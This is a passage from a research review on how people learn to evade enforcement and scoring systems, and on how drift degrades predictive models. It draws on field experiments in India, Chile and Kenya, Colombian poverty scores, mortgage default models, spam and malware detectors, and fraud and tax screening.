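### When a predictable campaign works best

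Banerjee and colleagues then used the model to look for the best campaign a station could run with 20 checkpoints in 120 days. The best campaign depends on what drivers already believe.

| Drivers' beliefs | Advance announcement | Best length | Share of checkpoints on road 1 | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated in Rajasthan | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| As estimated in Rajasthan | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
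| Correct | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| Correct | Yes | More than 22 days | Anywhere from 5% to 95% | 100% |

Given what drivers actually believed, police have to spread their checkpoints out, because many drivers need to discover for themselves that no road is safe from checkpoints and that the campaign hasn't ended. If drivers already know how police operate, they only need to learn that a campaign has begun. The quickest way to teach them this is to hold 18 of the 20 checkpoints on the busiest road for drunk drivers, one nearly every night. Without the other two checkpoints, drivers would know that roads 2 and 3 were free of police and would switch to them at once.

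In the third row of the table, drivers know that police nearly always choose road 1, and drunk driving falls by 97%. This goes against the idea that a system becomes weaker as people learn its pattern. Roads 2 and 3 each have a checkpoint only one night in twenty, but drivers are estimated to be so averse to meeting one that even this small chance keeps them off those roads.

The same chance would not deter the importer in the customs example, for whom fraud pays unless the chance of getting caught is above one in three. The model's estimate of what a driver loses at a checkpoint is very uncertain, with a standard error almost as large as the estimate. No police station has tried the 20-day campaign.

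### Fish sellers in Chile

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a popular and overfished species, every September while it breeds. For *Slippery Fish* (2022), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fisheries service during the 2015 ban to vary how its inspectors visited street markets. Sellers travel in fixed groups called circuits, which set up in the same markets on the same days each week. Inspectors visited 83 of the 106 circuits in the study. Anyone they caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings.

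The researchers varied the predictability and frequency of inspections independently. In 39 circuits, inspectors came at regular times, such as every Monday and Wednesday at nine, while in the other 44 the days changed from week to week. Inspectors visited 34 circuits twice a week and the other 49 once a week.

To find out who was still selling hake, the researchers sent mystery shoppers on about 900 visits to stalls. These trained surveyors posed as customers and tried to buy hake even when none was on display. The visits gave the researchers a measure of violations that didn't depend on what inspectors found, which few organisations with a risk-ranking system have.

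| Type of inspection | Effect on the share of stalls selling hake in any form | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Regular times | −6 points | 8 points |
| Changing times | −19 points | 9 points |
| Twice a week | −7 points | 10 points |
| Once a week | −16 points | 9 points |

These effects are relative to circuits with no inspections, where sales also fell during the month. Irregular visits were clearly more effective than regular ones, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time. Doubling the number of visits seems to have made them less effective, but a difference that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time.

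### Why more inspections might teach more

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the frequency result with a model in which sellers learn two things from every visit. Like the Rajasthan drivers, they revise their estimate *θ* of the chance that an inspector will come. They also learn how inspectors search, and so how to hide fish from them. A seller who earns *v* from hake and risks a fine of *F* can expect

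*v* − *Fθ*

from selling openly, and

*v* − *Fθ*(1 − *g*) − *k*

from selling it covertly, where *k* is the cost of hiding the fish and *g* is the chance that the trick works. The value of *g* rises with the number of inspections that the seller has seen.

Suppose hake is worth $30 a day to a seller, the fine is $200 and hiding the fish costs $5.

| Seller's experience | *θ* | *g* | Open sale | Covert sale | Best choice |
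|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any visits | 10% | 0% | $10 | $5 | Sell openly |
| After a few visits | 20% | 10% | −$10 | −$11 | Stop selling |
| After many visits | 20% | 60% | −$10 | $9 | Sell covertly |

Early visits discourage the seller, while later ones teach the seller how to keep selling despite inspections. Doubling the frequency of visits makes both effects happen sooner, so sales fall faster but also recover earlier. In a 30-period simulation of the model, frequent inspection did worse than less frequent inspection between periods 12 and 24, but did better again towards the end. By then sellers had little left to learn about the inspectors or how to get around them, so the greater chance of a visit was again the main difference. A one-month experiment could capture only the earlier part of this process.

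The shoppers saw some sellers keeping hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. Inspectors fined these sellers much less often, though many admitted to the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were using one of these methods, and after a fourth visit almost all were. Visits accumulated over the month, so their effect is hard to separate from the effect of time. But in markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected circuit, the shoppers found no hidden or frozen hake. In uninspected markets closer by, about 4% of sellers used these methods, so some knowledge of the inspectors had probably spread.

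Sellers also exploited the regular timetable. The same seller offered hake more often in markets and on weekdays that inspectors had not visited, and was less likely to hide it. This comparison is not fully randomized, because the fisheries service chose which market in each circuit to inspect.

Across inspected circuits with no other campaign, the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake fell by 18 percentage points. The share selling it in any form fell by 13 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. An agency that judged success by what was on display would therefore have overestimated it. The researchers did not tell the fisheries service which sellers were hiding fish because they had promised to protect the sellers' privacy. In the inspectors' records, a stall with hake hidden in the cooler looked the same as one that obeyed the ban. A model fitted to those records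 would have rated such stalls as low-risk, much as the simulated bank detector learned to accept successful thefts.

### Phone users in Kenya

Unlike those two experiments, the one Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) report in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* tested a learned score, with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They modelled it on digital credit, in which a lender uses data from an applicant's phone to decide on a small loan. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time, and some borrowers had already learned to manipulate the system. The researchers cite a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who studied one lender's approvals for several months with 30 SIM cards, worked out the algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

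Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to a score instead. Their app recorded more than 1,000 features of how participants used their phones, such as the number of calls they made or the time of day they sent texts. For some weeks the app only recorded behaviour. It then offered simple weekly rewards, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, which showed how easily people could change each behaviour. In the last stage it offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified the participant as, say, a high earner. Half of the experiment's comparisons depend on what participants knew at this stage. Some saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what each extra call or text would earn.

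### Pricing each feature

The simple rewards let Björkegren and colleagues put a price on manipulation. Suppose someone naturally sends *x* texts a week, and changing that number by *m* costs ½*cm*², so that each further text is harder than the last. If the score pays *β* per text, the person gains *βm* − ½*cm*², which is largest when

*m* = *β* / *c*

People therefore change a behaviour more when it pays well and costs little. Ordinary fitting ignores this. It picks a constant *α* and a weight *β* that minimise the average of

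(*y* − *α* − *βx*)²

where *y* is the amount that the rule-maker would like to pay that person. The manipulation-robust estimator replaces each person's natural behaviour with the behaviour that the rule itself would bring about:

(*y* − *α* − *β*(*x* + *β*/*c*))²

It applies the theory of strategic classification, using measured costs instead of assumed ones. When there are several features, each has its own weight and cost.

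The predictions get worse because people change their behaviour by different amounts. If everyone changed by the same amount, a different constant would correct for it. Someone at the 90th percentile of skill found it about twice as easy to change their phone habits as someone at the 10th, so a high score partly reflects skill at raising scores. The estimator accounts for this by averaging over how difficult people in the population find it to change their behaviour.

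For the high-earner reward, the two methods produced these rules, in US cents per action:

| Behaviour | Cost of changing it (*c*) | Weight from ordinary fitting | Weight from the robust method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | not used |
| Texts in the evening | 0.057 | not used | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

High earners tended to make more calls and send fewer texts. Ordinary fitting gives both counts a large weight, but the number of texts is far easier to change. By the formula above, a typical participant who knew the ordinary rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week and make one more call. The robust method cuts the weight on texts by almost three quarters, which reduces the expected change to about three texts a week. It leaves the weight on calls nearly the same.

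### Hidden and disclosed rules

Björkegren and colleagues then compared the two methods on real payments, for high income and several other targets combined. The table gives the typical error, the gap between what a participant received and what the researchers wanted to pay.

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
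| Reward offered, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Without manipulation, the robust rule had slightly higher error than the ordinary rule, because it gives up some accuracy in advance. When the formula was hidden, the two rules performed about equally. Disclosing the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule's error was only 9.3% above that of the hidden ordinary rule, so it avoided 59% of the increase (standard error 19 percentage points). For the high-earner target alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was too small to distinguish from noise.

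Participants who couldn't see the formula mostly failed to guess it. Only 39% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction that the formula rewarded, compared with 75% when it was shown on the screen. For example, someone trying to look rich might send more texts when the formula rewarded sending fewer. But these participants had little chance to learn, unlike the Bloomberg fraudster, who had months and 30 SIM cards. Each challenge lasted a week, they found out their payment only at the end, and the next week's challenge could be about something else.

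The Kenyan experiment therefore differs from the other two partly in what people had to learn. A driver has to find out which of three roads has police on it, and one trip can be enough. A fish seller has to find out which day the inspector comes and whether anyone looks in the cooler. People can't observe as directly how a score combines several features, even when it uses only three, as in the Kenyan experiment. That experiment shows how much people can do with a learned rule once they know it, but provides little evidence about how long they would take to discover it.

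The score also had little accuracy to lose, because phone behaviour explained less than 3% of the variation in participants' incomes. Manipulation could reduce the accuracy of a bank's fraud model by more, and attackers could gain more than $10 from it.

An organisation that wants to use the robust method needs to know how hard it is for people to manipulate the behaviour it scores, and a customs office is unlikely to be able to measure this by paying smugglers to try. Surveys may partly substitute for such an experiment. In an online appendix to the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) build rules from survey answers to hypothetical questions about changing phone habits. For the high-earner target, they predict that the survey-based rule would keep about four fifths of the robust method's advantage when the rule is disclosed. For a second target, performance on an intelligence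 test, they predict it would keep none, though the robust method's advantage there was already tiny.

### Enforcers who did not learn

In all three experiments, only the people subject to the rules adapted. The researchers in Rajasthan drew up the rotation in advance, the Chilean inspectors searched as usual, and nobody refitted the Kenyan rules to people's responses. The results are good evidence for the fixed-rule reading of the argument, at least where people can see enforcement happen, because drivers and fish sellers adjusted within weeks. They are not evidence for or against the tuning reading, because no authority used the outcomes of its checks to choose the next ones. The experiments were also too short to show the effects of years of retraining. The longest campaign in Rajasthan ran for three months, and the ban in Chile lasted one month.

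The Kenyan researchers did simulate retraining, using invented data chosen to show how badly ordinary fitting can go wrong. Their first rule had a squared error of 0.25 on the training data, but 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining on the new behaviour reduced the error to 1,491, but it rose to 4,215 in the next round and was still going up and down after 1,000 rounds. The models of retraining show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The robust rule had an error of 7.

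*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports a similar simulation but with the data from all previous rounds pooled. The error fell from 3,961 to 626 after one retraining, to 8 after two and to about 2 after a hundred, almost as low as the robust rule's. Tuning on past outcomes made this system much harder to game, as long as it kept its old data. The simulated rule-maker also knew the right answer for every person in every round, which a police force or a fisheries service never does.

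Suppose the police at the fixed sites in Rajasthan had used a model to choose each week's road from earlier catches. The stations' own records could not have shown whether deterrence or evasion had reduced the catch on road 1, because they contained no catches from other roads. The evidence that drunk driving had also fallen on road 2 came from the last night of checks, when the researchers sent police there even though their ranking had excluded it.

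## Historical records of scoring systems and their decline

Field experiments last weeks or months, but some governments and lenders have records of scoring systems that go back a decade or more. These records can show whether a system got worse. The reason is harder to establish, because nobody assigned the changes at random, and the economy may have shifted while people were learning the scoring rule.

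### Colombia's poverty score

In 1994, Colombian municipalities began interviewing households for a census of the poor. A formula turned each family's answers about housing, utilities, education and family members into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families that scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring program, but municipal staff conducted the interviews and entered the answers.

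Camacho and Conover (2011) found in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* that scores suddenly began to bunch just under the eligibility line when local officials received the formula. Their 2010 draft dates this to sometime after July 1997, when the national planning agency explained the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. The draft measures bunching by how far the share of people at each score drops at the line.

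| Year of interview | Estimated drop at the line |
|---|---|
| 1994 to 1997 | 0.02 to 0.08, not distinguishable from zero |
| 1998 | 0.87 |
| 1999 | 1.21 |
| 2000 | 1.42 |
| 2001 | 1.68 |
| 2002 | 1.57 |
| 2003 | 1.55 |

These figures are apparently percentage points. For example, if 4% of people scored just under the cutoff in 2001, about 2.3% scored just over it.

Most recorded scores match the recorded answers, so officials seem to have changed the answers before the program calculated the scores. The draft identifies about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the eligibility cutoff, compared with 50% of people in a national survey from 1993. In one municipality, the records show interviews with about 45,000 people in one day, all of whom scored 31. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, equal to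 about a third of the number who should have qualified.

Local politicians had a motive, because voters wanted the insurance. In the six months before a mayoral election, the drop at the eligibility line was larger in municipalities where the previous race had been closer. A race closer by one standard deviation went with a drop larger by 0.18 standard deviations. This estimate comes from only 132 observations, but the link disappeared when Camacho and Conover repeated the test for other months. Before officials had the formula, municipalities held unusually many interviews just before elections, because many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify.

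A recession in 1999 could have pushed more families below the line, but it would not explain a sudden drop at exactly 47. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which were not used to decide benefits, and found no drop at 47.

The first three premises of the argument were enough to undermine this system: the formula treated identical answers alike, officials knew how it worked, and they could change an answer by typing a different one. Families had a harder time manipulating their scores, although Camacho and Conover mention stories of people who hid possessions or borrowed children for the interview. Nobody retuned the formula as the bunching grew between 1998 and 2001, so the record supports the fixed-rule reading but gives no evidence about the effects of tuning.

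### Splitting cash deposits

A rule that isn't based on statistics can fail in the same way. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Someone with $27,000 in cash can avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days, a practice known as structuring. The limit is public, so nobody has to probe for it, and avoiding the report takes two more trips to the bank. Congress made structuring a crime in 1986.

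The $10,000 deposit limit was not set by fitting a model to past outcomes, yet people evade it, which counts against the idea that hand-written rules are safer than learned ones. But a rule that people evade can still be useful. Someone with $1 million would need at least 100 deposits to stay within the limit, and banks treat a long series of deposits just under $10,000 as a warning sign.

### What default models could not see

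Models that predict loan defaults are closer to the systems in the argument, because lenders fit them to past outcomes. In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied American subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued between 1997 and 2006. The share of these loans that lenders sold to investors, a process called securitisation, rose from about 35% in 1997–2000 to about 70% afterwards, according to the paper's 2009 draft.

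The models used facts that a lender could document, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. A loan officer could learn more by asking around, for instance that the borrower was about to lose a job or that an appraiser had inflated the home's value. A lender that keeps a loan has good reason to collect this information, but a lender that plans to sell the loan has little reason to, because investors can't verify the information and so won't pay extra for it.

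Suppose 100 applicants look identical to the model, but 50 of them have a 5% chance of default and the other 50 have a 25% chance. A careful loan officer can tell them apart and lends only to the first group, so a model fitted to these loans predicts a 5% default rate. If the lender stops separating the two groups and lends to everyone, the actual rate rises to 15%. The model still predicts 5%, even though nobody has falsified its inputs.

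Interest rates suggest that lenders stopped gathering information about borrowers beyond credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. In 1997, these two measures explained about 3% of the variation in borrowers' rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, so anything else a loan officer might have learned could explain much less of the variation.

Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to loans from 1997–2000 and used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. It predicted too few defaults for every year from 2001 to 2006. For loans issued in 2004, it predicted a default rate of about 6.1%, but 13.9% defaulted. The errors were larger for 2005 and 2006. The draft also shows how the errors changed when the researchers refitted the model on all earlier loans and then added the later change in house prices.

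| Loans issued in | Model fitted once, to 1997–2000 | Refitted on all earlier years | Refitted, with later house prices known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 points too low | 8.3 points too low | 4.9 points too low |
| 2006 | 25.5 points too low | 15.1 points too low | 6.1 points too low |

The first two columns of figures compare the same kind of model with and without further tuning, a comparison few historical records allow. Refitting on newer outcomes cut the error by about two fifths in both years. A real lender would have gained less, because the refitted models used two full years of outcomes for each loan, which a lender in 2005 would not yet have had for loans made in 2004. Even so, tuning on past outcomes improved these predictions. Unlike a customs office, a lender eventually learns the outcome of every case it approves.

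Falling house prices account for part of the remaining error in 2005 and 2006, but hardly any of the error for loans from 2001 to 2004. Several other results suggest that the lenders' behaviour contributed. From 2003, the errors were larger for loans with little paperwork, where a loan officer's own enquiries matter most, than for loans with more paperwork, even though both kinds were concentrated in largely the same areas. When Rajan and colleagues used the earliest low-paperwork loans to predict defaults on those from 1999 and 2000, before the boom in securitisation, the average error was close to zero.

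They also considered whether borrowers had temporarily inflated their credit scores. If so, those scores should have fallen soon after the loan. These drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, but the model did worst on borrowers with low scores.

### Model failure without private securitisation

If securitisation was the main cause, default models should have become more reliable after 2008, when private investors almost stopped buying these loans. Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested this in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, a working paper from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), an American bank regulator. They used millions of mortgages of all kinds issued between 2004 and 2016. They fitted a separate model to each year's loans and used it to predict defaults in every year of the period, which gave 169 comparisons. The results below are for loans to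 buy a home.

| Model fitted to loans from | Tested on loans from | Predicted defaults compared with actual |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | 37% too few |
| 2007 | 2006 | 47% too many |
| 2007 | 2015 | 363% too many |
| 2015 | 2007 | 84% too few |
| 2012 | 2013 to 2016 | From 20% too few to 5% too many |

The models did fairly well unless the economy had changed, in which case they did badly. Failures continued after 2008. A model fitted to loans from 2009 predicted 42% too many defaults in 2015, even though Kiefer and Mayock gave it the actual later house prices, interest rates and unemployment rates. Random forests, which are more flexible, were generally no better.

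Kiefer and Mayock explain this by noting that borrowers often stop paying when they owe more than their home is worth, perhaps after losing a job. A small down payment makes that likely when home prices fall but matters much less when they rise. For loans from 2007, borrowing the whole price of the home raised the chance of default by about 18 percentage points compared with borrowing less than 60% of it. For loans from 2016, the difference was 0.9 points. A model fitted in one period therefore gives the down payment the wrong weight in the other, even if no one tries to game it.

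The direction of the errors supports this explanation. When lenders neglect information that a model doesn't use, more borrowers default than the model predicts. In 2015, fewer borrowers defaulted than the 2007 and 2009 models predicted, as one would expect after an economic recovery.

The FDIC paper doesn't show that drift explains everything. Kiefer and Mayock name the Lucas critique as a second possible cause, because borrowers partly base how much they borrow on where they expect house prices to go. Most lenders also kept selling their loans after 2008, mainly to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac or through Ginnie Mae, all government-backed. In 2019 these three channels accounted for 61% of new mortgages, and private securitisation for 2%. Lenders may therefore have had some of the same reasons to neglect information, although Kiefer and Mayock describe the new buyers as few and well informed.

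Drift alone can evidently produce errors as large as those in the subprime study. It doesn't easily explain why that study's errors were worse for loans with little paperwork than for other loans in the same neighbourhoods, or why they began while house prices were rising. Lenders' behaviour probably caused part of the subprime failure, and the economy probably caused much of the rest, at least for loans from 2005 and 2006.

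Kiefer and Mayock also trained models on loans from a mix of good and bad years. This generally made the logistic regressions more stable but did little for the random forests. The logistic regression result agrees with the simulations in which pooling data from earlier rounds helped retraining to settle.

### Spam filters and malware detectors

Unlike most borrowers, spammers and malware authors try to beat the systems that screen them, but even here attacks are only one source of change. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett explains that spam changes over time both because different products and scams come into fashion and because spammers alter their messages to get past filters.

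Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012), in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, found signs that spammers were adapting in e-mails from January 2001 to July 2003. They condensed about 250,000 word counts into 20 combined features and averaged each feature for every quarter, separately for spam and legitimate mail. In the feature they show in detail, legitimate mail stayed almost constant while spam moved towards it in nearly every quarter. They report similar patterns for the other features. A change in which products were popular could have moved spam in any direction, so the steady movement towards legitimate mail suggests adaptation.

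This regularity gave the defender something to learn. Colbaugh and colleagues built a filter that assumes spammers will keep moving, by choosing its weights *w* to solve

min over *w*, max over *a* of [ Σ loss(*yᵢ*, *w* · (*xᵢ* + *a*)) − *α*‖*a*‖³ + *β*‖*w*‖³ ]

*xᵢ* is a past message, *yᵢ* indicates whether it was spam, and *a* is the shift in features that would cause the filter to make the most errors. The term with *α* penalizes large shifts, because a spammer's message must still convey the sales pitch. The term with *β* keeps the filter from fitting its training data too closely.

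They trained this filter and an ordinary naive Bayes filter once, on 2,000 old messages, and tested both on the next four years of mail. The ordinary filter lost substantial accuracy, while the new one lost almost none. The test is limited because the spammers in the archive were adapting to other filters. If many e-mail providers had used this one, spammers might have adapted differently.

In *SpamDam* (2024), filters for text-message spam also lost less of their performance when they were trained on more recent messages. The study used spam from real senders that people had reported on Twitter and Weibo, grouped it by quarter, and tested the filters on later quarters.

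The records for malware are longer and show steeper declines. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, trained detectors on earlier apps and tested them on later ones. The table gives the range for six detectors that examined the apps' code and permissions without running them. The F1 score combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Ranking quality is the chance that a random malicious app gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%.

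| Apps used for testing | F1 score | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| From the same period as the training data | 89–92% | 97–98% |
| From later years, nearer in time | 39–44% | 68–85% |
| From later years, further away | 28–36% | 80–85% |

F1 fell steeply, but ranking quality declined much less. Part of the problem may therefore be that the old cut-off score no longer suited the new apps. An organisation that checks the *k* highest-scoring cases doesn't use a fixed cut-off, so its results would probably decline less than F1 did.

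The way Kamol and colleagues labelled the apps could hide some of the decline. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus products had flagged it, and as harmless if none had. Malware that every product missed would therefore count as harmless, and a detector that also missed it would be scored as correct.

Other studies also found a decline but don't isolate its cause. *LAMDA* (2025) reports that standard detectors got worse on a collection of more than a million apps from the same years. In *Moirae* (2026), one detector trained on apps from 2011–2016 was 92% accurate on apps from 2017 but only 62% accurate on apps from 2021. The paper attributes such losses to changes in Android and its software libraries as well as in malware. *DRMD* (2025) also notes that legitimate developers keep adding features while malware authors imitate legitimate apps.

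*Moirae* also presents a new detector that runs each app and judges its behaviour without any training on the old samples. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%. The new detector differs from the older ones in many other ways, so this stability may not be due to the lack of training on past samples. In all these malware tests, the older detectors were not retrained as the apps changed, so the declines are little evidence of what regular retraining would have done.

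### How to tell adaptation from drift

The Colombian record is the strongest evidence of adaptation because the formula stayed the same while officials' knowledge of it changed at a known time. Researchers could also compare the scores with surveys that nobody had reason to falsify, and they found the most manipulation where politicians had the most to gain from it. The malware records are weaker evidence because the apps, the attackers and Android all changed at the same time.

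An organisation can look for similar comparisons in its own data. Suppose the customs office whose weekly finds fell from 40 to 25 divides its importers into those who can easily switch ports and those who can't. It has made the same number of inspections in each group throughout.

| Importers | Weekly finds before | Weekly finds a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Can easily switch ports | 24 | 11 |
| Can't easily switch ports | 16 | 14 |

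Finds fell by an eighth among the importers who can't switch. If drift affected both groups equally, finds among the others would have fallen from 24 to 21. The remaining loss of 10 finds a week is then an estimate of how much importers adapted. This assumes that nothing else affected the two groups differently. For example, the effect of a new trade agreement that mattered only to importers with a choice of ports would look the same as adaptation.

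The office would still not know whether those importers had given up fraud or learned to hide it. Random inspections can help answer this, as the mystery shoppers did in Chile. If the fraud rate in a random sample of these importers' shipments is as high as before, they are evading the checks. If it has fallen too, at least some have been deterred. The office also needs random samples from before the decline, so it has to start collecting them before it suspects a problem.

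To find out whether tuning is the cause, the office would also need to keep old versions of its model. It could then rank the same shipments with an old and a new version and see which ranked the frauds in the random sample higher. If 2% of shipments are fraudulent and the office inspects 10 at random each week, it will need almost five years to find 50 frauds for this comparison.

Such a comparison could also make the old version look better than it is. Importers who have learned to avoid the current model's checks may have gone back to routes that the old one would have flagged, much as spammers returned to old words in the experiment by Dalvi and colleagues. For a fairer test, the office would have to run both versions at the same time, at different ports chosen at random, and give importers time to adapt to each.

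## Fraud, tax and benefit screening in operation

Organisations rarely publish fair comparisons of old and new versions of their models. But banks publish their fraud losses, engineers describe how their detectors work, and government auditors report on the models that tax offices use. We can use this evidence to check each of the five premises against systems that screen real payments, tax returns and benefit claims.

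### How long a rule stays the same

At any moment, these systems treat similar cases alike, consistent with the first premise. An attacker can exploit that regularity only if it lasts.

Amazon's FraudFox, which helps decide which customer orders to investigate, adjusts its rule as outcomes come in. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, explain that it combines risk scores from several separate models. It gives each model a weight and adds up the weighted scores, as in logistic regression. When Amazon finds out whether an order was fraudulent, FraudFox updates the weights:

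new weights = old weights + *a* × *K* × (*z* − *y*)

Here *z* is 1 for a fraud and 0 for an honest order, and *y* is the probability of fraud that FraudFox predicted. *K* comes from the Kalman filter, a method for tracking moving targets, and changes uncertain weights more than well-established ones. The number *a* sets how much this order counts. If FraudFox predicted a 10% chance of fraud and the order turns out to be fraudulent, the error is 0.9, and the models that rated it as risky gain weight. If the order was honest, the error is −0.1, and those models lose a little weight.

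The cut-off for investigating an order depends on its price *v*:

cut-off = 1 − (*vd* − *c*) / (*v*(*m* + *d*) + *f*)

where *m* is the profit margin, *d* the share of the price that Amazon loses on a missed fraud, *c* the cost of an investigation and *f* the cost of bothering an honest customer. Suppose the margin is 10%, a missed fraud costs 90% of the price, an investigation costs $5 and an annoyed customer costs $20.

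| Price of the order | Score at which Amazon would investigate |
|---|---|
| $50 | 0.43 |
| $500 | 0.14 |
| $2,000 | 0.11 |

A thief whose orders score 0.30 would therefore get a $50 order through but not a $500 one. Butler and colleagues also prepare different settings for when the number of investigators changes, so an order that passes one month might not pass the next.

Tax offices can't adjust as quickly as Amazon. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the watchdog for the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), describes a model that picks the three most suspicious items on an individual's tax return. For 2021 returns, the earliest audits began in October 2022 and the model last ran in February 2023, before most audits had finished. Large-business audits that closed in the 2023 fiscal year had taken more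 than a year on average. An attacker who learned how the model picks items could exploit that for longer than a rule at Amazon, although auditors and their managers can add or drop items as they see fit.

### What outsiders can see

The second premise, that attackers see some of the system's decisions, holds for card payments, but what they see can mislead them. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, point out that investigators may review a payment after it has gone through and then block the card. A thief whose payment succeeds therefore can't be sure that the same pattern is safe. A thief with unlimited cards could get around this by using each one only once, but Lunghi and colleagues leave open how many cards a realistic attack would need. The supply of stolen card numbers is large. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks,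 says in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* that its intelligence unit recovered 2.77 million compromised card numbers in 2025. This doesn't show how many cards any one group holds, but a large group may have enough for the few thousand attempts made in the laboratory attacks.

Taxpayers learn far less from their own experience. The IRS audited 0.3% of individual returns for 2018, according to Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All*. At that rate, someone who files for ten years has a 97% chance of avoiding an audit. If a false deduction tripled the risk to 0.9% a year, that chance would still be 91%, so ten years without an audit would be almost no evidence that the deduction was safe.

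A firm that prepares returns for many clients could learn more. If it put the deduction on 5,000 of its 10,000 clients' returns, it could expect about 45 audits among those returns and 15 among the rest. The test would require large-scale fraud and at least a year of waiting, and the firm would have to explain 45 similar deductions to the auditors.

The IRS also protects its methods through secrecy. Its long-standing Discriminant Index Function (DIF) scores each return's audit potential, and much of the detail about it is blacked out in the public version of TIGTA's report. In June 2025 the agency had 126 active AI projects, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive for the public list or research that the agency could leave off it.

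Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Applicants soon know whether the money arrives, so they get an answer much faster than a taxpayer does. But a delay doesn't necessarily mean the model flagged the request, since a missing document or a slow office could also cause one.

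Secrecy can also end suddenly. Until 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports later obtained the model file and published an analysis with the magazine WIRED in 2023. Anyone with such a file can score any number of invented people, changing one detail at a time to see how the score changes, without alerting the city. That person would correspond to the attacker with full knowledge in the Milan bank experiments.

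### What outsiders can change

Complete knowledge of a model helps an attacker only if they can change the features that matter, which is the third premise. The Rotterdam model's features included age, sex and command of Dutch. A claimant can't change their age and would need years to learn Dutch, so the file made the model predictable but didn't make all of it easy to beat. The file was more valuable for letting outsiders check how the model treated different groups of people.

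Card thieves face similar limits. Some of the features used to score a payment depend on the customer's history, and others are hidden from the thief altogether, such as the number of recent frauds at a payment terminal. Lunghi and colleagues consider it extremely hard, and sometimes impossible, to find a real payment that produces the combination of features an attacker wants.

Other features are easy to change. Almeida, writing for the digital bank Nubank, imagines a health insurer that gives financial benefits to customers with a high predicted risk of heart disease. If customers report their own age, some will discover that the score rises steeply from about age 54 and will claim to be older than they are. The article gives no data on actual attacks.

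Almeida's remedies all make such features less useful or the search for them slower. An engineer can replace a customer's claim with older information from a trusted source, or drop the feature and accept a less accurate model. The engineer can also use broad bands instead of exact values. If a model treats all accounts less than a year old alike, a thief gains nothing by waiting from day 40 to day 50, but still benefits from waiting until day 366. An insurer could also accept only one application a month from each customer, so finding a cut-off with ten applications would take most of a year unless the attacker opened more accounts.

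Fraudsters can avoid many of these obstacles by persuading the account holder to make the payment, because the bank then sees the customer's usual phone, location and passcode. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Union's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), attributes more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers to such manipulation. UK Finance notes that investment scams often start with small payments that don't look unusual, which makes the larger ones that follow harder to detect. The simulated thieves in Milan benefited in the same way.

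### Where tuning directs attention

According to the fourth premise, tuning narrows a system's attention to patterns it already covers. FraudFox does nearly the opposite. Butler and colleagues expect fraudsters to test the system for holes and then gather just below the cut-off. When FraudFox learns from an order, it therefore gives it a weight of

*γ* = *β* e^(−*αD*)

where *D* is the order's distance from the cut-off and *α* and *β* are settings that the engineers choose. With *α* at 10 and *β* at 1, a fraud 0.02 below the cut-off has a weight of 0.82, while one 0.30 below it has a weight of 0.05. The first counts about 16 times as much, so each update directs attention to the place where attackers are most likely to have slipped through.

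This works only because Amazon eventually learns about many of the frauds it missed, for instance through cardholders' complaints. Butler and colleagues assume the clustering and illustrate it with a diagram, but they don't measure how close real frauds lie to the cut-off.

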